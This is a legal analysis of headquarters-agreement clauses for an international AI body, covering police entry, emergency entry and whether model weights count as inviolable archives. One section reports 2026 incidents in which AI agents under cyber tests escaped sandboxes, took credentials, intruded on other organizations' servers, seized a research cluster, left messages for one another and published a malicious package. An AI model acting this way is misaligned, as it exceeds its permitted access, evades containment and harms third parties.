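Police must also get consent from someone authorized to give it. Dikker Hupkes gives the example of a desk clerk who invites the police in after an incident in the lobby. The clerk's consent is invalid unless someone with authority has designated the clerk to give it. At the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, both the President and the Registrar could ask the Dutch authorities to keep order on the premises, but only the Registrar could consent to their entry. Dikker Hupkes recommends that host authorities keep a list of the people who may give permission. He also warns against too much formality, since nobody would benefit if police refused to help until they reached the correct official.

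A data hall makes this harder, because few people work there and it runs all night. In the resolution that approved the Bologna site, ECMWF (2017) limited the staff there to 20 people, whose only job is to run the data centre and its equipment, while the headquarters remain in Reading. If the AI body used the EMBL wording, which names only the Director General, a technician facing police at night would have to reach the head of the organization. The AI body should instead designate an officer on each shift and tell State H who it is. It should also tell the other staff that they have no power to consent, since some people will open a door to anyone in uniform.

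Consent can come with conditions. Wilfred Jenks, an early authority whom Dikker Hupkes quotes, wrote that local authorities may enter only for the purposes and on the conditions that the organization has accepted. The UN and Bonn agreements include conditions. For the bribery search, the AI body could let two officers into the engineer's office with an escort, have them leave their phones at the gate, and forbid them to connect anything to the network. If they went on to the storage room, they would be there without consent and State H would be in breach.

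None of the six entry clauses covers the organization withdrawing its consent during a search. The AI body should consent to entry only on the condition that officers leave when asked.

Premises and archives also have separate protections, as Dikker Hupkes stresses, even though the archives are usually inside the premises. The AI body could therefore let the police into the engineer's office without agreeing to give them the files on the computer there. It would be wise to put this in writing before the search, because an officer with a warrant for "documents and data" may assume otherwise.

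### Court papers, seizures and arrests

Many court procedures begin with the delivery of court papers. Under the UN agreement, nobody may serve legal process in the headquarters district without the Secretary-General's consent, and the Criminal Court and Bonn agreements have similar rules. The restriction applies even to papers that don't concern the organization, so a process server could not hand an engineer divorce papers in the AI body's data hall, but could do so outside the gate or at the engineer's home.

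Some agreements make exceptions. The Common Fund for Commodities, which has its seat in the Netherlands, has a special rule on service of legal documents in its Dutch agreement because its founding treaty allows certain lawsuits against it. Dikker Hupkes also notes a rare clause in the 1997 protocol of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, that limits inviolability for judicial enquiries and the execution of judgments. An AI developer that sells services to companies can expect some founding states to propose one of these exceptions.

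The ban on legal process extends to seizing private property on the premises. Police may not seize an engineer's own phone while it is in the data hall, and bailiffs may not repossess servers there that the AI body leases from a manufacturer. But if the protection depends only on location, it ends when the property leaves the premises. Police who suspected the engineer of copying weights to a private drive could search the engineer's bag on the public road. If they found the weights, they would hold a copy, and the AI body would have to rely on the protection of its archives or property to get it back unread.

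Police who want to arrest the engineer have to wait at the gate unless the AI body lets them in, but it can shorten the wait. The UN, Europol, Criminal Court and Bonn agreements all let the organization expel people who break its rules, so the simplest solution may be for the AI body's guards to walk the engineer out to the police. If the guards cannot manage this, the Criminal Court and Bonn agreements also let the organization ask the police to come in and remove someone.

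The organization must not shelter fugitives. The UN's duty covers people avoiding arrest or service of court papers and people the United States wants to extradite. The Bonn text's list is narrower and includes people with a criminal judgment or arrest warrant against them and people the police are chasing after catching them in the act. Under the Bonn text, the AI body could let an engineer stay at work while the police were still asking questions without breaking this duty, because no court would have issued a warrant.

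If the AI body did shelter the engineer, State H still could not send in the police. Dikker Hupkes states clearly that an organization's failure to meet duties like this one does not lift its inviolability. State H would have to complain and, if the agreement provided for it, take the dispute to arbitration. Without this rule, the host would be the judge of whether a suspect was inside, though the rule may seem too generous to the organization.

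The clauses on refuge also cover only people, not data. If a criminal group hid stolen files in an account on the AI body's servers, the AI body would not be harbouring a fugitive, so police would have to request the files under the general duty to cooperate with the authorities. An organization should take such requests seriously, but Jenks thought it must judge the facts for itself, because it cannot become the instrument of one state in criminal matters.

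### Two exceptions for criminal investigations

Some hosts have insisted on more access for their police. The EMBL agreement with Italy presumes the Director General's consent to entry in natural disasters and fires, as many agreements do in some form. It also presumes consent "when crimes shall be prosecuted", except for crimes committed in the exercise of the laboratory's official activity.

This may be a sensible compromise for a biology laboratory. Italian police can enter if an employee assaults a colleague or steals from the cash box, but not over a dispute about the research itself. The exception is much less helpful to an AI developer. If a publisher persuaded prosecutors that training on its books was a crime, the AI body could reply that training is its official activity, and the police would need consent to enter. If an engineer sold the weights for private gain, that would fall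 outside the official activity, so the police could enter to investigate. The AI body might welcome this if it wanted help finding the leak.

The most worrying case is a crime by a user, such as someone outside the organization using the model to plan an attack. The attack is not part of the AI body's official activity, and the Italian wording does not require the crime to have taken place on the premises. Read literally, that wording would let State H's police enter the data hall to look for the user's logs. With many thousands of users, there would probably be such a crime to investigate on most days.

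It is also unclear whether the Director General can refuse entry. In the International Criminal Court's agreement, the presumption of consent in emergencies applies only if the police cannot reach the Registrar or a designated staff member in time. The EMBL clause has no such limit. A presumption normally gives way to contrary evidence, and an express refusal by the Director General is fairly good evidence that consent is absent. But if a refusal always defeated the presumption, the clause would be of little use to prosecutors, which is presumably not what Italy intended. The agreement also leaves open who decides whether a crime belongs to the official activity. In practice, the police officers seeking entry would make the first decision.

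Police who entered the premises would face limits on what they could take. The EMBL agreement protects the laboratory's property and files from confiscation, requisition and similar measures. But that clause does not call the files inviolable, and an officer who copies a file and leaves the original has arguably confiscated nothing. The AI body would have to argue that copying is a form of "administrative or judicial constraint", which the agreement also bans, but only for files used directly for the laboratory's goals. Weights would easily meet that condition, but a log of staff entering the building might not.

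Under the Dutch agreement on Allied Headquarters, police need the consent of the Commander or Director to enter, who must give it immediately if the police have written authorization from the public prosecutor at the regional court of appeal. The same article preserves the inviolability of archives and other official documents, so police can enter the building to make an arrest or examine a crime scene, but they cannot read the alliance's files while they are there.

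The Tractatenblad text gives State H's police less power than the Italian text in two respects. First, a senior prosecutor must approve the entry, so an ordinary officer cannot decide alone that the conditions are met. Second, a commander who wrongly refuses entry breaks the agreement, but the refusal does not count as consent. The police would have to take the matter up through their government, because disputes under the agreement go to negotiation and, if that fails, usually to NATO's council. However, the organization has no right to weigh the reasons for the search, and the article does not let it attach conditions.

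If weights, checkpoints and logs are archives, officers searching the AI body's data hall under this arrangement could arrest the engineer and take fingerprints from a rack, but they could not read the disks and would have to leave them alone. If weights are not archives, the Dutch wording would give them little protection beyond what the rules on property provide. The value of the compromise therefore depends on a definition of archives that its drafters wrote with paper in mind.

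There is also a practical weakness. A guard in a paper archive can see whether a visitor opens a cabinet, but an officer who spends a minute alone behind a rack in a data hall could attach a small device that the AI body might not find for months. A host that had decided to steal the weights would need only a pretext to get someone into the room. Encryption would help protect the disks, but it would help less with chips that are running the model.

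The AI body should resist the Italian clause, and State H may reasonably find the Criminal Court's wording too strict for a site with hundreds of employees. They could instead agree on different entry rules for different parts of the premises. For the offices, the AI body could accept a duty like the one in the Dutch agreement, to admit officers at once if a senior prosecutor has authorized the search in writing. To enter rooms that hold servers, storage or network equipment, investigators would always need the AI body's express consent and an escort. Most evidence of bribery, assault or fraud by staff would be in the offices, apart from the logs, which the AI body could copy and hand over without letting anyone near the machines.

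## Entry without express consent in fires and other emergencies

If a fire starts in the AI body's data hall at night, State H's fire brigade may arrive while everyone with authority to let it in is asleep. Many headquarters agreements provide for presumed consent, which lets the host state treat the organization as having agreed to entry when nobody has. The agreements differ on what counts as an emergency and on whether the authorities must first try to ask for consent.

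### The basic clause and its variants

The basic version of this exception is in the Netherlands' agreement with the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which settles claims between the two countries in The Hague. The agreement, printed in Overheid.nl's *Briefwisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de President* (1990), allows the authorities to enter without express consent only if there is a "fire or other disaster", it requires "prompt protective action", and they have been unable to obtain express consent from the Tribunal's President or the President's designee. Dikker Hupkes assumes that a medical emergency would also count, and he reads the last condition as requiring a serious effort to make contact.

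That last condition is badly worded, because if the President answers the phone and refuses, the Dutch authorities could argue that it has "not been possible to obtain" consent and go in anyway. Dikker Hupkes's reading is better, since it makes little sense to presume the consent of someone who has just refused it. Europol's 1998 agreement, as published on Overheid.nl, avoids the problem by presuming consent only if neither the Director nor a designated official "can be reached in time".

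| Organization (agreement with the Netherlands) | Emergencies covered | Must the authorities try to make contact first? |
|---|---|---|
| Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1990) | Fire or other disaster requiring prompt protective action | Yes |
| Permanent Court of Arbitration (1999) | Any immediate threat to life or property | Yes |
| Europol (1998), International Criminal Court (2007) | Fire or other emergency requiring prompt protective action, or reasonable cause to believe that one has occurred or is about to occur | Yes |
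| UN Environment Programme (1997), European Space Agency (2008) | An emergency requiring prompt protective action | No |
| Eurocontrol, NATO's command at Brunssum | No clause | No clause |

The Europol wording gives the host more freedom to enter. Firefighters who respond to a false alarm do not breach the agreement if they had good reason to believe the alarm, and they can enter before anything has happened. Dikker Hupkes sees value in preventive entry when a terrorist attack is imminent, and thinks the basic clause may sometimes allow it too.

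The phrase "about to occur" is risky for an AI developer because State H might regard a planned training run, or a test of the model's hacking skills, as the beginning of an emergency. The need to contact the director is a useful limit, because a danger that is still days away leaves plenty of time to phone.

Where an agreement does not require the authorities to contact the organization first, Dikker Hupkes thinks they may enter immediately. He still advises them to ask if there is time, and to tell the head of the organization as soon as they can afterwards. *Basic principles governing a headquarters agreement*, which the International Criminal Court's Assembly of States Parties approved before negotiations with the Netherlands, would have presumed consent in any emergency without requiring contact. The final agreement added a contact requirement and the words about reasonable cause, so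 each side gained something.

The UN's humanitarian coordination office in The Hague includes a Humanitarian Data Centre, but the emergency clause in its recent host agreement, Overheid.nl's *Gastlandverdrag tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Verenigde Naties* (2017), is essentially the same as the Criminal Court's and contains nothing specific to computers. State H's negotiators would probably offer the AI body the same standard text.

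### Consulates, embassies and two fires in Moscow

The Tribunal's clause closely resembles Article 31(2) of the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which lets the authorities assume consent "in case of fire or other disaster requiring prompt protective action". The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations has no such exception for embassies. According to Dikker Hupkes, states debated one intensively and rejected it because it would limit inviolability too much. In the United Nations' record of the *Twenty-second meeting* (1961), the Soviet delegate, Tunkin, argues that the International Law Commission had "wisely decided" to allow no exceptions and that this matched established practice.

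Consulates have weaker protection in general. The 1963 rule on entry covers only the part of the building that the consulate uses exclusively for its work. Embassies hold more secrets, and every state that receives embassies also sends them. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, an introduction to the 1961 treaty, describes a state's diplomats abroad as "in a sense hostages" who may suffer if that state breaks the rules at home. A government that wanted a fire exception for the embassies in its capital would have had to accept one for its own embassies in hostile countries.

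The Inter-American Juridical Committee, a legal advisory body of the Organization of American States, says that the 1961 Convention permits no exception to the requirement of consent and that later state practice confirms this. *The Abuse of Diplomatic Privileges and Countermeasures* (1986) notes, however, that lawyers have always disagreed about entry to protect human lives. The Convention leaves the decision to the ambassador, and American diplomats in Moscow have both allowed and refused entry.

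When fire broke out on the top floors of the US embassy in Moscow in August 1977, Ambassador Malcolm Toon refused to let Soviet firefighters into the communications centre and some of the most sensitive offices. Officials later said this made the damage particularly severe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *150 Forced to Flee Blaze at U.S. Embassy in Moscow*.

In March 1991 the embassy burned again, and this time senior officials called the Moscow fire brigade at once. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that it would have been "unconscionable" to risk the lives of several hundred people by not calling. US Marines escorted the firefighters for about half an hour, until the Marines' respirators ran out. The firefighters could then move freely through the building for much of the two hours when the fire was at its worst. *Soviet Firefighters Stole U.S. Documents at Embassy*, in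 the Los Angeles Times, reports that the State Department later said the firefighters had stolen computer disks and other documents, some of them classified. The disks came from open offices that staff had left in a hurry. The most sensitive areas were locked, and nobody had broken into them.

Accounts of the theft differ. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the Washington Times reported that four KGB officers dressed as firefighters took secure telephones and communications equipment. The State Department found no evidence that anyone had stolen or compromised such equipment. But it blamed firefighters for the missing disks, and the ambassador protested to the Soviet foreign ministry.

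No one had to presume consent in 1991, since the embassy had asked for help. The AI body would face the same problem whether its consent was express or presumed. Smoke might force its guards to leave the hall, and for the next hour or two the only people near the weights would be employees of State H.

### Agreements with no emergency clause

If the AI body's headquarters agreement did not mention emergencies, State H might argue that every promise of inviolability contains an unwritten exception for them. Dikker Hupkes reports that several scholars support some version of this argument. Muller thinks the written emergency clauses express, "for all practical purposes", a general rule, though he acknowledges that some agreements have no such clause. The best-known of these is the UN's agreement with the United States. Brandon, writing about that agreement in 1951, thought it implied consent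 in natural disasters and when the authorities honestly believe that someone is about to commit a crime on the premises. Duffar would imply a right to enter only the premises of organizations that do dangerous work or lack an adequate security service of their own, and admits that this is controversial.

The main argument against an implied fire exception comes from the law on embassies. States made embassies inviolable without such an exception, so it cannot be part of what "inviolable" means. The variety of written clauses also counts against an implied one, since it is unclear whether it would require a phone call or cover emergencies that have not happened yet. Dikker Hupkes concludes that the host state may presume consent only where a text says so. In his view, the duty to protect the premises does not justify presuming consent in other cases, even though a host that stood outside and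 watched them burn would create "a very unwanted situation". He recommends a side letter or an assistance protocol, and an up-to-date list of people to call.

The comparison with embassies has two weaknesses. States considered a fire exception for embassies and voted for a text without one, whereas a headquarters agreement may be silent because nobody raised the subject. Reciprocity is also missing, because the AI body has no territory on which State H keeps an embassy. Still, Dikker Hupkes's conclusion is safer for model weights. Brandon's exception for crimes would let police enter on an honest suspicion, which is less than many countries require for a search of a private house. Duffar's exception for dangerous work might always apply to an advanced AI developer.

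If people were trapped in the AI body's burning hall, however, State H should go in and rescue them, regardless of the agreement's terms. International law can excuse some breaches in extreme need, and the other member states seem very unlikely to sue over a rescue. A Council of Europe committee recommended in 1969 that agreements copy the consular fire exception, but thought an organization with its own emergency services might not need one.

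Some hosts could also justify entry under a national security clause. Switzerland's agreement with the International Labour Organization and Canada's with the International Civil Aviation Organization contain such clauses, as does the European Patent Organisation's 1973 protocol, under which each member keeps the right to take "all precautions necessary in the interests of its security". A government relying on this wording would have little need to prove that there was a fire. Dikker Hupkes accepts that the wording would technically permit a host to override inviolability, and calls such clauses an anomaly that seriously threatens the whole system.

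### What firefighters may do inside

The Criminal Court's clause presumes consent to "any necessary entry". Europol's refers only to "entry", but Dikker Hupkes sees no practical difference, because both clauses exist to deal with the emergency. Under either clause, an officer who leaves the burning battery room therefore has no consent to enter the storage room at the other end of the building.

Consent to enter must include consent to act against the emergency, since entry alone would not put out a fire. The 2017 agreement for the UN humanitarian office supports this reading, since it requires the Dutch authorities to take "the necessary action" to protect the premises against fire. State H's firefighters could break down a door, soak a rack, switch off machines that are feeding the fire with electricity, or move a smoking battery cabinet into the car park. Outside an emergency, each of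 these acts would be unlawful interference with the AI body's property.

Entering to put out a fire does not justify copying files, since copying does nothing to fight the fire. The same agreement separately bans the search or seizure of the office's property and makes its archives inviolable, and neither rule has an exception for emergencies. The Tribunal's 1990 agreement has the same structure. Even if weights did not count as archives, the ban on searches would at least stop police who entered during an emergency from going through the AI body's disks.

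Removing the disks is harder to judge. If water from the hoses is about to flood the storage room, firefighters who carry the disks outside may be saving the only local copy of the weights. State H would then have to return the disks at once, unread. If the police kept them overnight for safety, that would be a seizure, and the AI body could not easily tell whether anyone had copied them.

Presumed consent also ends with the emergency. An investigator who comes the next morning to find the cause of the fire has time to ask permission. Presumed consent may end sooner under a clause that requires contact. If the AI body's shift officer arrives while the fire is still burning, the authorities can no longer say that they could not contact anyone, and the officer could keep them out of the storage room, as Toon kept them out of the communications centre.

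### Battery fires, coolant leaks and theft

A fire in the hall's backup batteries meets every version of the clause. The main difficulty is how long the emergency lasts, because lithium batteries can reignite hours after the flames are out. The fire brigade would have good reason to leave people in the building overnight, and the AI body would have just as good a reason to want its own people back inside with them.

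It is less clear whether a coolant leak would justify entry. Many AI data halls use liquid to cool their chips, and a burst pipe could ruin a row of servers in minutes. But Dikker Hupkes reads the basic clause as requiring protective action by the host state, and the AI body's own technicians are best placed to close the valve. Unless the leak threatened people or the water supply, State H would have no reason to enter under the Tribunal's wording, which also requires a "disaster". The Permanent Court of Arbitration's wording would come closer to allowing entry, since wet servers are property under immediate threat. Still, it would be strange if the host had a right to enter just to protect the AI body's equipment from a leak in the body's own cooling system.

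The AI body might instead need water or electricity from outside because of the leak. If such services fail, the Europol agreement and the 2017 UN agreement require the Netherlands to give the organization the same priority as essential government bodies. That priority would probably help the AI body more than police entry.

Suppose next that State H's intelligence service learns that an engineer is sending the weights to State N. A theft in progress calls for prompt action and threatens property, so it seems to fit the Court of Arbitration's wording. It fits the words "fire or other emergency" less well, because lawyers often read a general term in light of the example beside it, and a theft is not much like a fire. If theft counted, burglary, fraud and leaks to the press might count as well, and State H could use the emergency clause in place of a search warrant.

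State H also has time to seek consent. The full set of weights takes over an hour to leave the building, which is long enough to call the shift officer, who can stop the transfer faster than police who have never seen the hall. The clause would matter most if the shift officer were a suspect, because the call would then warn the thief. None of the clauses in the table makes an exception for that case. State H could call another designated official or the head of the organization, and could post officers at the gate to arrest the engineer on the way out.

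### A model that attacks other networks

State H may one day want to enter because the model is doing damage elsewhere. This problem was largely hypothetical until the summer of 2026, when two leading developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests of their hacking skills.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the most detailed account. The company was running tests in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. AI agents that were stuck on difficult problems found flaws in a software service inside OpenAI's network and used the service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. They then searched for the answers to those problems. On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, and over the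 next few days agents ran commands on dozens of its servers and took some private data. They also took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. It stopped the test runs and isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and restricted researchers' access to it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face had already found the intrusion with the help of its own AI-assisted monitoring and had reported it to law enforcement.

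The news led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations, in incidents going back to April. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

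If the AI body's model did this from State H, State H's police would have trouble relying on the Europol and Criminal Court clauses. The part about reasonable cause applies only to an emergency "on" the premises, and here the damage would be on somebody else's servers, perhaps in another country. The part about an existing emergency does not mention a place, which helps State H. But Dikker Hupkes describes emergency clauses as a bridge between the host's duty to protect the organization and its duty to stay out, and a model that attacks a hospital's network does not endanger the AI body. State H could answer that a fire brigade may surely enter a burning building to save the house next door. The Court of Arbitration's wording would suit State H best, since it does not specify whose life or property must be under threat.

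The need for contact would work badly here. During most of the intrusion into Hugging Face, nobody at OpenAI responsible for responding seems to have known about it. A shift officer at the AI body might, in good faith, mistakenly tell the police that everything was normal. This risk is State H's strongest reason to want a clause that lets it act without the organization's agreement.

The same incidents suggest that police entry would rarely help, though. Before 20 July the police would have needed evidence that led to OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI itself had not made the connection. Anthropic found its incidents only after the attacks were over. In OpenAI's case, Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own servers, and OpenAI itself stopped the test runs behind it. An officer facing identical racks would not know which ones to switch off, and switching them all off could destroy other projects'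 work since their last checkpoints.

State H could more simply disconnect the hall's network cables outside the fence. This would stop a model inside the hall from reaching the internet over those lines, without giving any official a chance to copy the weights. It might still breach a promise to secure the organization's communications, and it would not undo anything the model had already done elsewhere.

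If police did enter, "necessary" should limit them to stopping the model. Once the machines are off, the attack is over and the police should leave. State H might argue that it must also take the weights, because the danger lasts as long as the AI body has them and could restart the model. But this would turn a rule about fires into a power to confiscate the AI body's most valuable asset. Taking the weights is also unnecessary, since OpenAI secured its model by encrypting it and limiting who could use it, and the AI body could do the same while the other member states observed.

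### Who decides that there is an emergency

State H has a good argument that the decision belongs to its authorities, at least at first, because they receive the emergency call and have no time for a hearing during a fire. Dikker Hupkes agrees that the host has considerable discretion over whether there is an emergency and whether it needs prompt action. A later review can be more objective, but he thinks it should presume that the authorities judged correctly unless clear evidence shows otherwise, because the host and the organization owe each other good faith. State H could add that the AI body has its own reasons to play down an accident, such as its reputation and the cost of stopping a training run.

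The AI body would answer that this deference developed for fires, which anyone can see and which fire officers understand better than judges or particle physicists do. When a model misbehaves, the AI body has the expertise, and the evidence is in logs that State H is not entitled to read. The host may also want the weights, and an emergency that only its own intelligence service can see would give it a good opportunity to take them. The International Court of Justice's opinion on UNRWA concerned alleged abuse, not an emergency, but its objection to letting one state judge alone applies similarly here.

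Review after an entry would come too late to protect the weights. Under the Tribunal's agreement, a dispute can go to three arbitrators only after three months of trying to settle it. Europol's agreement gives each side two months just to appoint its arbitrator. Arbitrators could decide that there had been no emergency and that State H broke its promise, but they could not undo any copying of the weights.

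The AI body should therefore accept State H's judgment about fire, smoke and danger to life, but not about the behaviour of models. Its headquarters agreement needs a separate procedure for emergencies involving model behaviour. Without one, the best existing clause is the one that requires a phone call, provided that someone who understands the machines always answers.

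## Whether weights, training data and logs count as archives

Police who enter the AI body's data hall by invitation, or to deal with a fire, still may not read its archives. This rule protects the weights only if they count as "archives," a word that in everyday speech suggests old paper records rather than computer files.

The AI body could also defend the weights as its property, but the protection of property often has more exceptions than the protection of archives. For example, under the Tractatenblad's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities of the International Maritime Satellite Organization* (1983), companies could sue INMARSAT, which ran communications satellites for ships, over its commercial activities. If they won, they could ask a court to seize its ordinary property. The protocol's article on archives has no exceptions. If the AI body had these terms and lost a case against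 a supplier, bailiffs could seize much of its property, but not its archives.

### Definitions in existing agreements

The World Bank's founding articles make its "archives" inviolable but do not define the term. The EU's protocol on privileges does the same, though the EU's Court of Justice has since interpreted the term to include documents of any date, type and medium. Without a definition, a state can argue for the everyday meaning.

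Section 4 of the General Convention, as published by the United Nations (1946), protects the UN's archives and "all documents belonging to it or held by it". A document therefore does not have to be in an archive in the everyday sense or belong to the UN. CERN's 2004 protocol, printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities* (2007), covers documents "in whatever form", which removes any doubt about electronic ones. The UN wording probably includes them too. The 1961 treaty on embassies does not mention computers either, but the law on embassies protects official correspondence on paper or in electronic form, according to CCDCOE's *Scenario 02*, a legal guide from a cyber defence centre linked to NATO.

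The International Criminal Court's agreement with the Netherlands adds "materials" without defining the word. It must mean something other than papers and documents, since the same sentence lists those separately. The drafters may have been thinking of physical evidence, such as weapons and clothing, which a criminal court keeps. The word does not seem limited to items in transit, because the clause covers materials "held by the Court" as well as those "being sent to or from the Court". If it includes a rifle in a storeroom, it is hard to see why it would exclude a file of weights.

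Swiss agreements protect the storage device. Switzerland's 2004 agreement with the Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, makes "all documents and data storage media" inviolable. The equivalent term is "data media" in the 1993 Swiss agreement with the International Committee of the Red Cross, and "data carriers" in the agreement published by the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (2022), a mediation organization. The three terms look like translations of one formula. Under it, police may not read a disk, whatever it contains, so the protection doesn't depend on whether weights are documents. But the disk must belong to the organization or be in its possession, which may not be true of rented storage.

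Switzerland and the ICRC amended their 1993 headquarters agreement in 2020. The Swiss government's *Switzerland and ICRC adapt to the challenges of digitalisation* (2020) quotes a Swiss official as saying that the 1993 text no longer allowed the ICRC to meet its new challenges. The wording on data media may not have been the problem, since the Swiss government's *Switzerland and ICRC sign protocol amending headquarters agreement* also mentions changes in how the ICRC managed its staff. Still, the amendment is a reason not to assume that the older Swiss formula fully protects digital records.

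Other agreements list digital material by name. INMARSAT's 1981 definition of archives includes "data recordings" and "computer programmes", and the amended version (in the Swiss legal database LexFind) keeps both. Europol's protocol (in the Latvian legal database likumi.lv) covers "computer and media data" and allows similar material to be added by unanimous opinion. British legislation on the EU's delegation in London, *The European Union and Euratom*, has a similar list and also covers all other information in the listed items.

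The broadest definition is in the ICRC's 2022 agreement with Luxembourg. Raab-Gray and Marelli (2025) explain in *Inviolability in the digital era* that the agreement treats data, software and equipment (including servers, cables and power distribution units) as archives. They consider the protection of hardware consistent with UN and state practice. Both work for the ICRC, however, and an organization's own lawyers have good reason to prefer a broad reading.

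| Organization and text | What is inviolable | Do weights fit the words? |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank, founding articles | Archives | Only if "archives" includes current working files |
| UN, 1946 | Archives and all documents it owns or holds | Only if a file of weights is a document |
| CERN, 2004 | The same, with documents "in whatever form" | Only if a file of weights is a document |
| International Criminal Court, 2007 | Archives, documents and materials | Probably, as materials |
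| Global Fund, 2004 | Archives, documents and data storage media | Yes, through the disk that holds them |
| INMARSAT, 1981 | Archives, including data recordings and computer programs | Yes, as one or the other |
| Europol protocol | Archives, including computer and media data | Yes, as data |
| ICRC, Luxembourg, 2022 | Archives, including data, software and equipment | Yes |

### The World Bank's files in a Canadian court

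The most useful ruling on the meaning of "archives" is the Supreme Court of Canada's *World Bank Group v. Wallace et al* (2016). The World Bank was involved in financing the $2.9 billion Padma bridge project in Bangladesh. Its internal investigators looked into allegations that representatives of the Canadian engineering company SNC-Lavalin were planning to bribe Bangladeshi officials for a contract. The Bank shared some of its findings with the Canadian police, who used them to get permission for wiretaps. Prosecutors then charged four men with bribing foreign officials.

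The accused wanted to challenge the wiretaps by attacking the sworn statements the police had used to obtain them. The sergeant who prepared them had made no handwritten notes and had lost all the emails, according to Law Times' *Partial voluntary disclosure of documents did not amount to waiver of immunity*. So the accused asked for an order requiring two of the Bank's senior investigators to come to court and produce documents. The trial judge agreed in 2014, reasoning that the documents were not archives and that the Bank had waived its protection by taking part in the police investigation.

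The Supreme Court unanimously set the order aside in April 2016. It held that the protection covers "the entire collection of stored documents" of the two World Bank institutions concerned, as quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *SCC strikes down subpoena of World Bank employees*. Nobody may search or seize those documents or compel the Bank to produce them. The Court relied on the text's ordinary meaning and purpose. The Daily Star's *Padma bridge case* quotes the Court describing protection of the whole collection as "integral" to the proper working of an organization. The law firm Steptoe points out that the Court also declined to ask whether the Bank needed the protection in this case, because the articles contain no such condition.

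The Court's reading makes sense, because if "archives" meant only closed files, documents would be unprotected until about the time they stopped mattering. A court in State H could then order the AI body to produce this week's logs but not those from ten years ago.

The accused had sought the order against two investigators, but the investigators also had immunity for their official work. If the AI body's staff had the same immunity, State H could not get around the rule on archives by summoning an engineer who knows the passwords.

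The Court also held that the protection of archives cannot be waived, either expressly or by implication. The Bank's articles allow it to waive its officers' immunity but have no such provision for archives. The ruling makes it easier for an organization to cooperate. The AI body could give State H's prosecutors one user's log without opening the rest to them, although the copy it handed over would lose this protection. State H also could not treat years of friendly cooperation as a waiver.

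Like the Bank's articles, CERN's protocol lets the organization's council waive immunity from legal process but has no provision for waiving the inviolability of archives. Other agreements may produce different results. The International Criminal Court's agreement refers to the "termination or absence" of inviolability for its documents, so its drafters evidently thought the protection could end.

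The BCCLA, a civil liberties association in British Columbia, opposed the Bank's position. It argued that an organization whose investigation leads to criminal charges should not be able to withhold its files from the defence, because they may contain evidence that helps the accused. It said courts should recognize an implied waiver in such cases.

This objection is serious, and the Court in *Wallace* did not have to face it in its most difficult form. It found that the accused had not shown that the files were likely to help their challenge to the wiretaps, so it would have refused the order even if the Bank had no immunity. A court with good reason to think an organization's files would clear someone might be less willing to follow *Wallace*, and courts outside Canada do not have to follow it.

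### From documents to weights

The simplest argument for the AI body is that an organization's archives are its documents in any medium, and that weights qualify because they are information fixed in a medium and held for the body's official work.

The premise about archives is strong. *Wallace* supports it even where a treaty protects only "archives", and the UN and CERN texts also protect documents. State H could still argue that the World Bank's wording covers only records that someone has filed for keeping, as the Canadian trial judge may have thought, but it would have to explain why the Supreme Court was wrong.

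The premise about weights is also mostly sound. A file on a disk is fixed in a medium, and running the model is the AI body's official work. Under the UN wording, a document only has to belong to the organization or be held by it, so the AI body does not need to prove official use.

Whether weights are "information" is less obvious, because people can't read them directly. An engineer who opens the file sees trillions of numbers and learns very little. But compressed photographs and encrypted messages are also unreadable until a program decodes them. Unlike these, weights can't be decoded back into something a person wrote or photographed. They do carry information from the training data, however, and a model can sometimes reproduce passages of it word for word.

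The argument also depends on the unstated premise that any information fixed in a medium is a document, and this premise is its weakest point. A punched card that controls a loom fits that description, but a lawyer might hesitate to call it a document. *Wallace* supports treating all stored documents as archives, but it does not settle whether every stored file is a document, because the case concerned the records of an investigation, which are documents on any definition.

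### A working tool or a record

State H's lawyers would say that weights are a tool. People keep records to show what happened or what someone decided, whereas the AI body uses its weights to produce answers. For more than a century, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures kept the metal cylinder that defined the kilogram. The cylinder mattered more to the Bureau's work than most of its files, but it was not part of the archives in any normal sense.

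One reply is that a thing can be both a tool and a record. Europol's staff search its databases every day, and Europol's definition of archives includes "computer data". An accountant's ledger is also both. But these are imperfect analogies for weights, because databases and ledgers record facts about the world directly, while weights do so only indirectly.

A blueprint is a better comparison. It is a document even though its purpose is to get a machine built, and INMARSAT's definition covers such drawings as "graphic representations". Weights are more like a blueprint than a machine because they do nothing until someone loads them into a computer. Unlike the metal kilogram, they can also be written down. At a thousand numbers a page, a model the size of Kimi K3 would fill 2.8 billion pages, and anyone who typed the numbers back in would have the same model. State H would find it hard to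 deny that such a printout was a document.

The comparison to a blueprint is imperfect, because a thief needs only enough chips to use stolen weights but may need years to build a machine from a stolen blueprint. This difference makes weights more sensitive, so it is no reason to protect them less.

The closest analogy in a treaty is software. INMARSAT's protocol treats satellites and their control equipment as property, and computer programs as archives. Its drafters evidently thought that a program could be part of the archives even though it is also a useful tool. State H could answer that programs would not have needed listing if they were already archives, and that the Europol and British lists mention data but not programs. The INMARSAT list begins with "includes", which could introduce either a clarification or an extension. The definition also applies only to INMARSAT's own protocol,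 so the AI body could cite it as evidence of how states use the word "archives" but could not rely on it directly.

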